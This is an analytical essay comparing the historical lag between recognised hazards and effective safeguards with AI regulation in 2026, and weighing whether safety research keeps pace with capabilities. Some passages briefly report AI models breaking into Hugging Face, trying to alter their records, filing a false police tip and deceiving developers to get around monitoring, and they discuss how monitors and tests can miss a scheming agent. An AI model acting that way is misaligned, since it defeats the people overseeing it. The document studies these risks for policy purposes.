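Six historical cases can serve as a small reference class, a set of past cases used to judge how likely a new event is or how quickly it will happen. In the table, a hazard counts as credibly known once qualified people had publicly described it and given good reasons. A safeguard counts as effective once it changed what most of the relevant people or companies did. Historians could reasonably argue for other dates.

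| Hazard | Credibly known | First effective safeguard | Lag | What prompted action | Could people undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding boilers on American steamboats | 1817 | 1852, federal inspection | 35 years | Explosions that killed hundreds of people within a year | Not the deaths, but each new boiler could be safer |
| Leaded petrol in the US | 1925 | 1975, unleaded petrol for new cars | 50 years | Lead ruined the devices that cleaned exhaust | Lead in the air fell quickly, but brain damage in children was permanent |
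| Unsafe car design in the US | 1954 | 1968, federal standards | 14 years | Ralph Nader's book and a scandal at General Motors | Not the deaths, but each new car could be safer |
| CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | 1974 | 1989, Montreal Protocol | 15 years | The discovery of the ozone hole | Mostly, over many decades |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1976, US research guidelines | 3 years | A warning from the researchers themselves | Perhaps not, if a dangerous organism had escaped |
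| Year 2000 computer problem | 1971 | 1999, mass repair of software | 28 years | A deadline nobody could move | Mostly, since people can repair software after it fails |

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous, and some public health scientists objected before the fuel went on sale in 1923. In 1924, five workers died at a New Jersey plant that made the additive, and dozens fell ill, some with violent hallucinations. The manufacturer suspended sales, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference.

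A month before the conference, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. After the conference, a committee of experts examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no clear cases of poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use over many years might change this and asked for more publicly funded research. Congress never funded it. Sales resumed, and for about forty years the industry paid for most of the research on whether its product was safe.

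The committee's conclusion was defensible in 1926, when there were fewer cars and nobody had breathed the exhaust for long. The mistake was not giving an independent body the job of checking again. METR's judgement in October 2026 that Anthropic's models posed a low risk is similar in one respect, because it also depended on something that was changing, in this case the models' limited abilities.

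In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that ordinary Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. The first effective safeguard came partly from efforts to reduce other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut those pollutants, and they did it with catalytic converters. Because lead destroys the converters, most new American cars needed unleaded petrol from the 1975 model year. Americans' average blood lead level fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

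### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 researchers had an easy method for joining DNA from different species. Scientists who heard about the method at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger.

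In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The next February, about 140 researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. The precautions included sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the lab. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of American biology, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

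The rules on recombinant DNA research came before anyone had died, which makes them the most encouraging case for people who hope to see safeguards before AI agents become hard to control. Biologists doing the research had raised the alarm in 1974, and the employees' letter of July 2026 was a similar warning from people working on AI. But the biologists had little money at stake, and one agency could enforce the rules by withholding grants. Frontier AI developers are competing for enormous revenues and do not depend on a public agency for funding.

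The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments shows that a profession can act quickly on a danger it only suspects. It is unclear whether the pause and the NIH rules that followed averted a disaster. Later experiments suggested that the risk was lower than people had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, came to regret it.

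### What six cases can show

The median lag in the table is about 21 years, but it depends heavily on the choice of dates. It would be eight years if the lag for leaded petrol started in 1965, with Patterson's evidence; the lag for the year 2000 problem started in 1993, when a widely read article brought it to managers' attention; and the lag for CFCs ended in 1978, when the United States banned most aerosols that contained them. The table supports a lag of years to decades but is not enough for a precise forecast.

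The table also includes only famous cases in which someone eventually acted. It leaves out false alarms that people rightly ignored. It also leaves out hazards that people still tolerate, which makes governments look more responsive than they are, and crises that officials handled so smoothly that few people remember them, which makes governments look slower than they are.

Most of the lags also include a long period of learning from accidents. American steamboats blew up for decades, and engineers learned something about boilers from each explosion. Cars were killing about 50,000 Americans a year by the time Congress set safety standards. People can learn this way from agents that cause limited damage, but not from an agent that nobody can stop, so waiting for accidents before regulating is a worse plan for loss of control than it was for cars.

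The year 2000 problem arose because programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would have read 2000 as 1900. Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong when the date changed. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy did much less and also had few failures. Defenders answer that those countries relied less on old custom-made software and could copy fixes that others had already worked out. The dispute is hard to settle because repairs that worked would also have removed the evidence that they were needed. If AI safeguards succeed, sceptics could likewise argue that they were unnecessary.

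Still, the cases suggest that knowing about a hazard is rarely enough to make governments act. They usually acted after something else changed, such as a run of deaths or the arrival of a substitute. Governments negotiated the ozone agreement quickly after scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, partly because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell replacements. AI also has few frontier developers and very few makers of the best chips, which should help governments act quickly, but it has no obvious substitute that would let those companies keep their profits.

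By the table's standard, the danger of losing control of AI became credibly known no later than May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Counting from Wiener's 1960 warning would add 63 years to the response time. The first binding rules came within three years of the 2023 statement, which is fast compared with most other cases in the table. Whether the rules are effective is a harder question.

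### The laws and promises of December 2026

| Measure | Does it bind companies? | Dates | Does it cover loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Yes, for the most capable models |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses | Not yet | December 2027 and August 2028 | Only indirectly, through human oversight of particular systems |
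| California's SB 53 | Yes | Since 1 January 2026 | Yes, mainly through planning and reporting |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet | 1 January 2027 | Yes, in nearly the same way |
| US federal law | No general frontier safety law | New Congress in January 2027 | No |
| China | Yes, for public AI services | Broader legislation planned | Mainly in voluntary guidance |
| Paris Call | No | 9 November 2026 | Yes, by name |
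| UN framework | No, only a request | Within a year of 23 November 2026 | Probably, if countries agree on one |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and its obligations have taken effect in stages. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect their models and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which includes loss of control among the risks they must examine. The largest fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

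In July 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the Act, its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. The rules for standalone systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were supposed to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the rules applied. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, notes that the Act's basic approach stayed the same.

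The postponement did not weaken the rules that matter most for loss of control, but it shows that a legislature can pass a requirement before anyone has worked out how companies should meet it. The same could easily happen with rules for agents, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control.

### How the state laws define loss of control

California moved much faster than the EU. Lawmakers introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the same governor vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, while SB 53 mainly requires them to describe their safety plans and follow them.

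AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and they may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

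SB 53 also makes companies report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

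On a plain reading of the law, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control, because nobody was hurt. The deception clause might have applied, since OpenAI's models sometimes tried to alter their records, but the company could have argued that this did not make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's false police tip would almost certainly not have been reportable. Companies would therefore not have to report many of the small warning signs that Shah's argument depends on.

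New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but has somewhat stricter reporting rules. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by investigating slowly. But neither state's deadline would have helped with the early Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic discovered the model's January break-in only in August.

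The California and New York laws also cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the ones behind the Hugging Face break-in. Large developers have to send summaries of the risks from this internal use to the state, normally every three months. They can choose another reasonable schedule themselves in California, but need the state's agreement in New York. New York is also creating an office that can write further rules without waiting for the legislature.

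The two laws partly solve a problem with voluntary commitments, because a state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. They do much less to stop the developer from weakening that framework, because it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. Anthropic could therefore still have dropped its pause promise in February 2026, as long as it explained why.

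The state fines are also small. The law firm MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum fines by 90% before the law took effect, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's limit is $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a much smaller share for the leading developers, compared with 3% in the EU.

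Enforcement may be the bigger weakness. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI rules, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Congress's first steamboat safety law, passed in 1838, had a similar flaw. It required boiler inspections but set no proper test, and boilers kept exploding until a stronger law in 1852 introduced pressure tests and a federal inspection service.

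The threshold of 10²⁶ operations will also become outdated. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, a developer could match a January 2026 model by December with about 40% of the computing power, and the new model might fall outside both laws. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

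### Washington after the midterms

The federal government has spent more effort on limiting state AI laws than on replacing them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Six months later, House members from both parties proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

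The incidents of summer 2026 got senators' attention. By 10 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill that both parties might support. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that their main reason was an Anthropic researcher's resignation. A few days later, Everett and Gold judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to act before the elections was essentially gone. By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass in time was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

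Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Any bill will still need the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as an opportunity to pass lighter rules instead of what he calls heavy-handed ones. Such a compromise could repeat the history of SB 1047 and SB 53, in which lawmakers got a law quickly by asking for less. If it also overrode state laws, it could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now.

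### What governments have promised

Since 2023, China has had binding rules for companies that offer generative AI to its public, mostly about content and registration. Its official guidance on AI safety discusses loss of control, but companies do not have to follow it. The government also plans broader AI legislation but has not yet enacted it. The plan deserves to be taken seriously because China can impose rules on its own companies quickly once its leaders decide to.

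The most specific international promise is the Paris Call, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 23 November, President Macron claimed the backing of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign on the first day.

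The Paris Call declaration names loss of control as a risk, and developers who sign it promise mechanisms to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". That wording fits the incidents of 2026 better than SB 53's definition of a critical incident does. The promise on outside testing is much weaker, since developers will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements. A company that already lets in few evaluators could sign without changing anything. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration too weak.

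Macron suggested making agreement to the principles a condition for selling in a country's market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants something similar for small countries. She said that anyone who buys access to an AI model should be able to cut it off in an emergency. This would protect Barbados from a faulty service, but it wouldn't stop an agent already running on computers elsewhere.

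Mottley was speaking at a summit that her government and the United Nations held in Bridgetown on 23 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called there for a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, and Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants countries to develop it within a year. The framework would include common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). In September, Guterres had warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

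The UN Secretary-General can ask for an AI framework but cannot make countries agree to one, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Countries negotiating the ozone treaty took two and a half years to get from a general agreement to cooperate, in March 1985, to the first binding limits, and they had begun talking well before that. Agreeing on an AI framework in a year would be very fast, especially since 111 of the countries at the UN's first AI dialogue, in July, had never taken part in any discussion of AI. A smaller agreement among the few countries with frontier developers would be quicker, but the two that matter most have shown little sign of wanting one.

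### The mismatch of speeds

In June 2026, five months before he set out principles for a federal law, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on why policy has fallen behind. He compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time, he writes, AI can go from "an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses", his phrase for systems equal to a nation of brilliant experts.

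He thinks policy is usually slow for good reasons, since governments have grave powers and often lack the information to use them well. He also describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which people struggle to foresee a technology's effects early on, and by the time the effects are obvious, the technology is hard to change. Leaded petrol is an example, because by 1965 nearly every car on American roads used it.

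Amodei thought it was right to ask only for transparency in 2023 and 2024, because strict rules might have missed the real dangers while creating a lot of paperwork for companies. He says that when safety requirements are fixed in advance, those that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95% of the effort. Companies can rewrite their own policies when that happens, but a law is much harder to change.

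By June, he thought Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had settled the matter and it was time for binding rules. He wanted the government to treat frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Under his proposal, outside testers would check the largest models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block a model that failed. He admitted that the steps policymakers were taking were at least a year behind the technology.

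If Congress needs several years to act, waiting for clear evidence means that rules will arrive years after the evidence does, and a company that expected rapid progress in 2023 should have allowed for that. Amodei could reply that no strict law would have passed in 2023 anyway, and the veto of SB 1047 is some evidence for this. The transparency laws also gave officials something to build on. But he still advises against getting "ahead of ourselves" with rules for more extreme dangers, so Congress might have to start again when those dangers appear.

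### Acting fast in a crisis

Some people reply that ordinary legislation is the wrong comparison. When seven people in the Chicago area died from poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982, US regulators required tamper-resistant packaging within about six weeks. In March 2020, Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. These people think governments look slow because AI has not yet frightened them enough, and that forecasts are biased if they assume governments will keep acting as they do now, which some call sleepwalk bias. Amodei hoped in June that policy could now move "much faster than usual".

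This reply is partly right. The long lags in the historical table mostly come from governments that felt little pressure, and SB 53 shows that even an ordinary legislature can pass an AI law in nine months. But in both of these crises the people responding already knew what to do, since manufacturers knew how to seal a bottle and Congress knew how to send people money. A frightened government could order AI companies to stop training within days, but an order to align a superintelligence reliably would only work if the companies knew how to do it.

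Quick government action also requires a crisis that leaves people able to respond. The Hugging Face break-in was such a crisis, but it caused too little damage for Congress to pass a bill in the months that followed. A much worse incident would probably lead Congress to pass one, but agents might be harder to stop by then.

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, American regulators let the aircraft keep flying for more than four months. They grounded it three days after the second crash, in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration could act that quickly after the second crash because Congress had given it emergency powers over aircraft decades earlier. No American agency clearly has the same power over frontier AI models.

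## Whether safety research keeps pace with AI capabilities

Laws and company promises can only require safeguards that somebody knows how to build. Researchers keep finding better safeguards, but these will arrive in time only if they keep pace with agents, which are also improving. Many measurements show AI capabilities growing rapidly, while measurements of safeguards are scarcer and mostly cover one kind of failure at a time. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, and people disagree about whether this will help safety as much as capabilities.

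### How long a task an agent can do

METR's best-known measure of capabilities is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The model may finish much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, so someone who already knew the software would need less time.

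METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had reached about 12 hours. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

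The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks that long. In May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Its new assessment in November, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier version of the plot. At that rate, task length grows eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months.

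The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the estimated horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples of task length are also not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

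Real work is messier than these tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections based on benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of what an agent can do in an office. But agents' estimated success rate on OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October, so they are improving quickly at real work too, from a lower starting point.

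### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different measure, pretraining loss, for 13 of its models. It shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, before they reward the model for good answers. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

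One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) instead suggests that OpenAI was partly catching up, because it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The figures are consistent with this. If the new rate held from February to November, the average fall since late 2022 was just under 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate. A twofold acceleration would still matter, though much less than a sevenfold one.

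The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small.

Loss also leaves out a large part of AI progress. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Similarly, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, a difference due largely to o3's reinforcement learning. If capabilities can rise quickly while loss stays flat, a sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean a sevenfold acceleration in capabilities.

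Two broader measures of capability, ECI and MCI, show no matching break in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

### Whether progress was steady

Shah had told Wiblin in December 2025 that AI progress still looked steady. His evidence was *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which he worked on with the research organisation Epoch AI. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because models go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined scores from many benchmarks into one measure of capability that runs from 2020 onwards.

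A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. On the fourth, which showed no acceleration, models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also combines scores from many benchmarks. In a comment on METR's work, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the best models' scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and that the rate was roughly constant before and after. OpenAI's models drove that change, and Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Each company's progress may have sped up only once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, in which case the two accelerations would not be a reason to expect a third.

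Shah was therefore about right if "steady" means that no model leapt far ahead of the trend. But the trend had become steeper by the time he spoke. Developers have half as much time to respond when progress doubles in speed, even if it remains smooth.

AI may already be further accelerating AI development inside the companies. Newsroom America reports that METR's November study of Anthropic found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge this finding.

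### How fast safeguards are improving

Few people have measured the same safeguard repeatedly, but the UK's AI Security Institute has tracked how long its experts need to get past the protections that stop models from giving dangerous biological advice. It reported at the end of 2025 that this time had risen from minutes to hours across successive models, though the experts still found a way through every system they tested. This is real progress against misuse by people, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent would stay under control when nobody was trying to misuse it.

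Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 break-in comes closer, and newer models did much better on it. But those models came out after the incident, so they might have improved on similar cases without becoming more careful in general.

The pace of safety research depends heavily on whether training carries over from one situation to another. If it does, one good method can prevent failures that nobody has thought of. Otherwise, researchers have to fix each failure separately, while more capable agents keep getting into new situations where they can fail.

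Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported a hopeful result in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). After they trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. By contrast, training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

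The last result shows that a test alone can be a misleading measure of progress, because a developer that looked only at the test would have thought both methods worked.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he wrote that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to new contexts, but developers apparently cannot yet count on this.

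### Two rates with no common unit

The rates of progress in safeguards and capabilities can't be compared directly because they are measured in different units. Researchers measure capabilities by a model's loss or by how many hours a human would need for the tasks an AI can complete, and they measure safeguards by the percentage of attacks blocked or tests passed. Nobody knows how many percentage points safeguards must improve for each hour added to the length of those tasks.

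AI agents can do more harm even as safeguards improve. Suppose researchers cut the share of agents' serious violations that a monitor misses from 10% to 5%. If agents meanwhile do ten times as much work and attempt 1,000 violations a month instead of 100, the number that get past the monitor rises from 10 to 50. More capable agents might also do more damage with each violation, or learn to avoid the monitor.

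OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a practical way to make the pace of AI capabilities depend on progress in safety research. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures of capability but sees drawbacks in using loss as the measure. Since loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a company could stay within the limit and use reinforcement learning to gain more capability. As Lorica notes, this would push companies towards a kind of training that has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods.

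The milestones look like the harder half of Pachocki's proposal. Loss is an imperfect measure, but a company can calculate it the same way every time. No equivalent measure exists for how well people understand an agent, and METR was not even confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk.

### Shah's case that AI will help both equally

AI could change the pace of both safety and capabilities research by doing the research itself. Shah expects it to speed up both about equally, because he thinks they involve nearly the same work. A safety researcher looks at what is going wrong with current models, predicts what will go wrong with the next few models over perhaps a year, and then does fairly normal machine learning research to fix it. An AI system that can design, run and interpret experiments to make a model better at coding should be able to do the same to make a model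 more honest.

He accepts that the two kinds of research differ more today, but expects the differences to be relatively small by the time AI can automate research. He therefore sees little reason to prepare specially for automated safety research now, and thinks people can adapt once they see what the systems are like.

Shah adds the condition that companies must be "willing to spend compute on it". AI systems that do research need computing power to think and to run experiments, and a company could use nearly all of that power to build its next product. Safety research would then progress much more slowly than capabilities research, even if AI were equally able to speed up both.

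Equal acceleration would also leave the order of events unchanged. Suppose an agent too dangerous for current safeguards is three years away at today's pace, and adequate safeguards are four years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, the agent arrives in 18 months and the safeguards in two years, which is still too late. Shah's argument can therefore reassure people who already expect safeguards to arrive in time, but not those who expect them to be late, unless AI helps safety more than capabilities or safety research gets a larger share of the computers. The AI Futures Project, for example, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary even if AI speeds up safety research.

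### AI systems as researchers

There is now good evidence that AI can choose experiments well. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a model acted as the researcher on eight problems, ranging from choosing training data to making models resist manipulative prompts. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent did the programming each time, which separated judgement about experiments from coding skill.

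Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and gave them the same coding agent and the same 40 hours on a powerful chip. They compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem. If a model reaches the human's result in 10 hours of computing when the human needed 20, it is twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

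The quality of the final results rose much more slowly than the speed at which models reached a given result. Quality doubled about every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Speed is very useful when a decent answer is enough, but a safeguard that stops a weak agent and fails against a strong one may be little help, however quickly researchers find it.

The strongest human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored smaller improvements, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but none of the human submissions did either, so this is limited evidence against AI models as researchers.

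In the main experiment, researchers could score their work on a sample like the one in the final test. In a variation that bears directly on safety research, Jaffe and Sherburn removed this score on four of the problems, and the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts had kept their scores, so the comparison with them was unfair, and four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. But you would expect such a drop if AI systems doing research depend heavily on knowing whether they are succeeding.

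AI systems can already do safety research well when its results can be clearly scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to fix one known fault, such as deception or excessive flattery. The agents' best methods could beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. The comparison favours the agents because the humans got a single attempt, but the experiment still supports Shah's claim that much safety research is ordinary machine learning.

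AI systems do worse at deciding which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, a separate benchmark from TasteVal, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

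### When nobody can check the result

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute give the most detailed argument against relying on AI for safety research. They argue that the plan could fail even if every AI doing the research is honest.

Under one plan, each generation of AI agents helps to make the next one safe and to estimate the probability that it is secretly pursuing its own goals. People use the new generation only if the estimated probability is low enough. If an error makes the estimate too low, people could end up using a dangerous agent, which would then help to assess its successor.

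Capabilities researchers usually find out quickly when they are wrong, because they train a model, test it and see a disappointing score. Safety researchers can't run the corresponding test, because they would have to put a powerful agent in a position to do serious harm and see whether it did. Instead, they study weaker models, test for honesty and look for signs of bad intentions inside the network, and then judge how much they can infer about the powerful agent. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is unreliable on such questions.

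Combining the evidence is also difficult. If five independent tests each have a 20% chance of passing a dangerous agent, the agent will pass all five about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003). If the tests all miss the same agents, that chance rises to 20%. AI systems doing safety research may share more blind spots than a group of people would if they have the same training, and they could produce so many studies that nobody can trace which ones rest on the same assumption.

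People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some errors might also be so strange that no reviewer would look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested.

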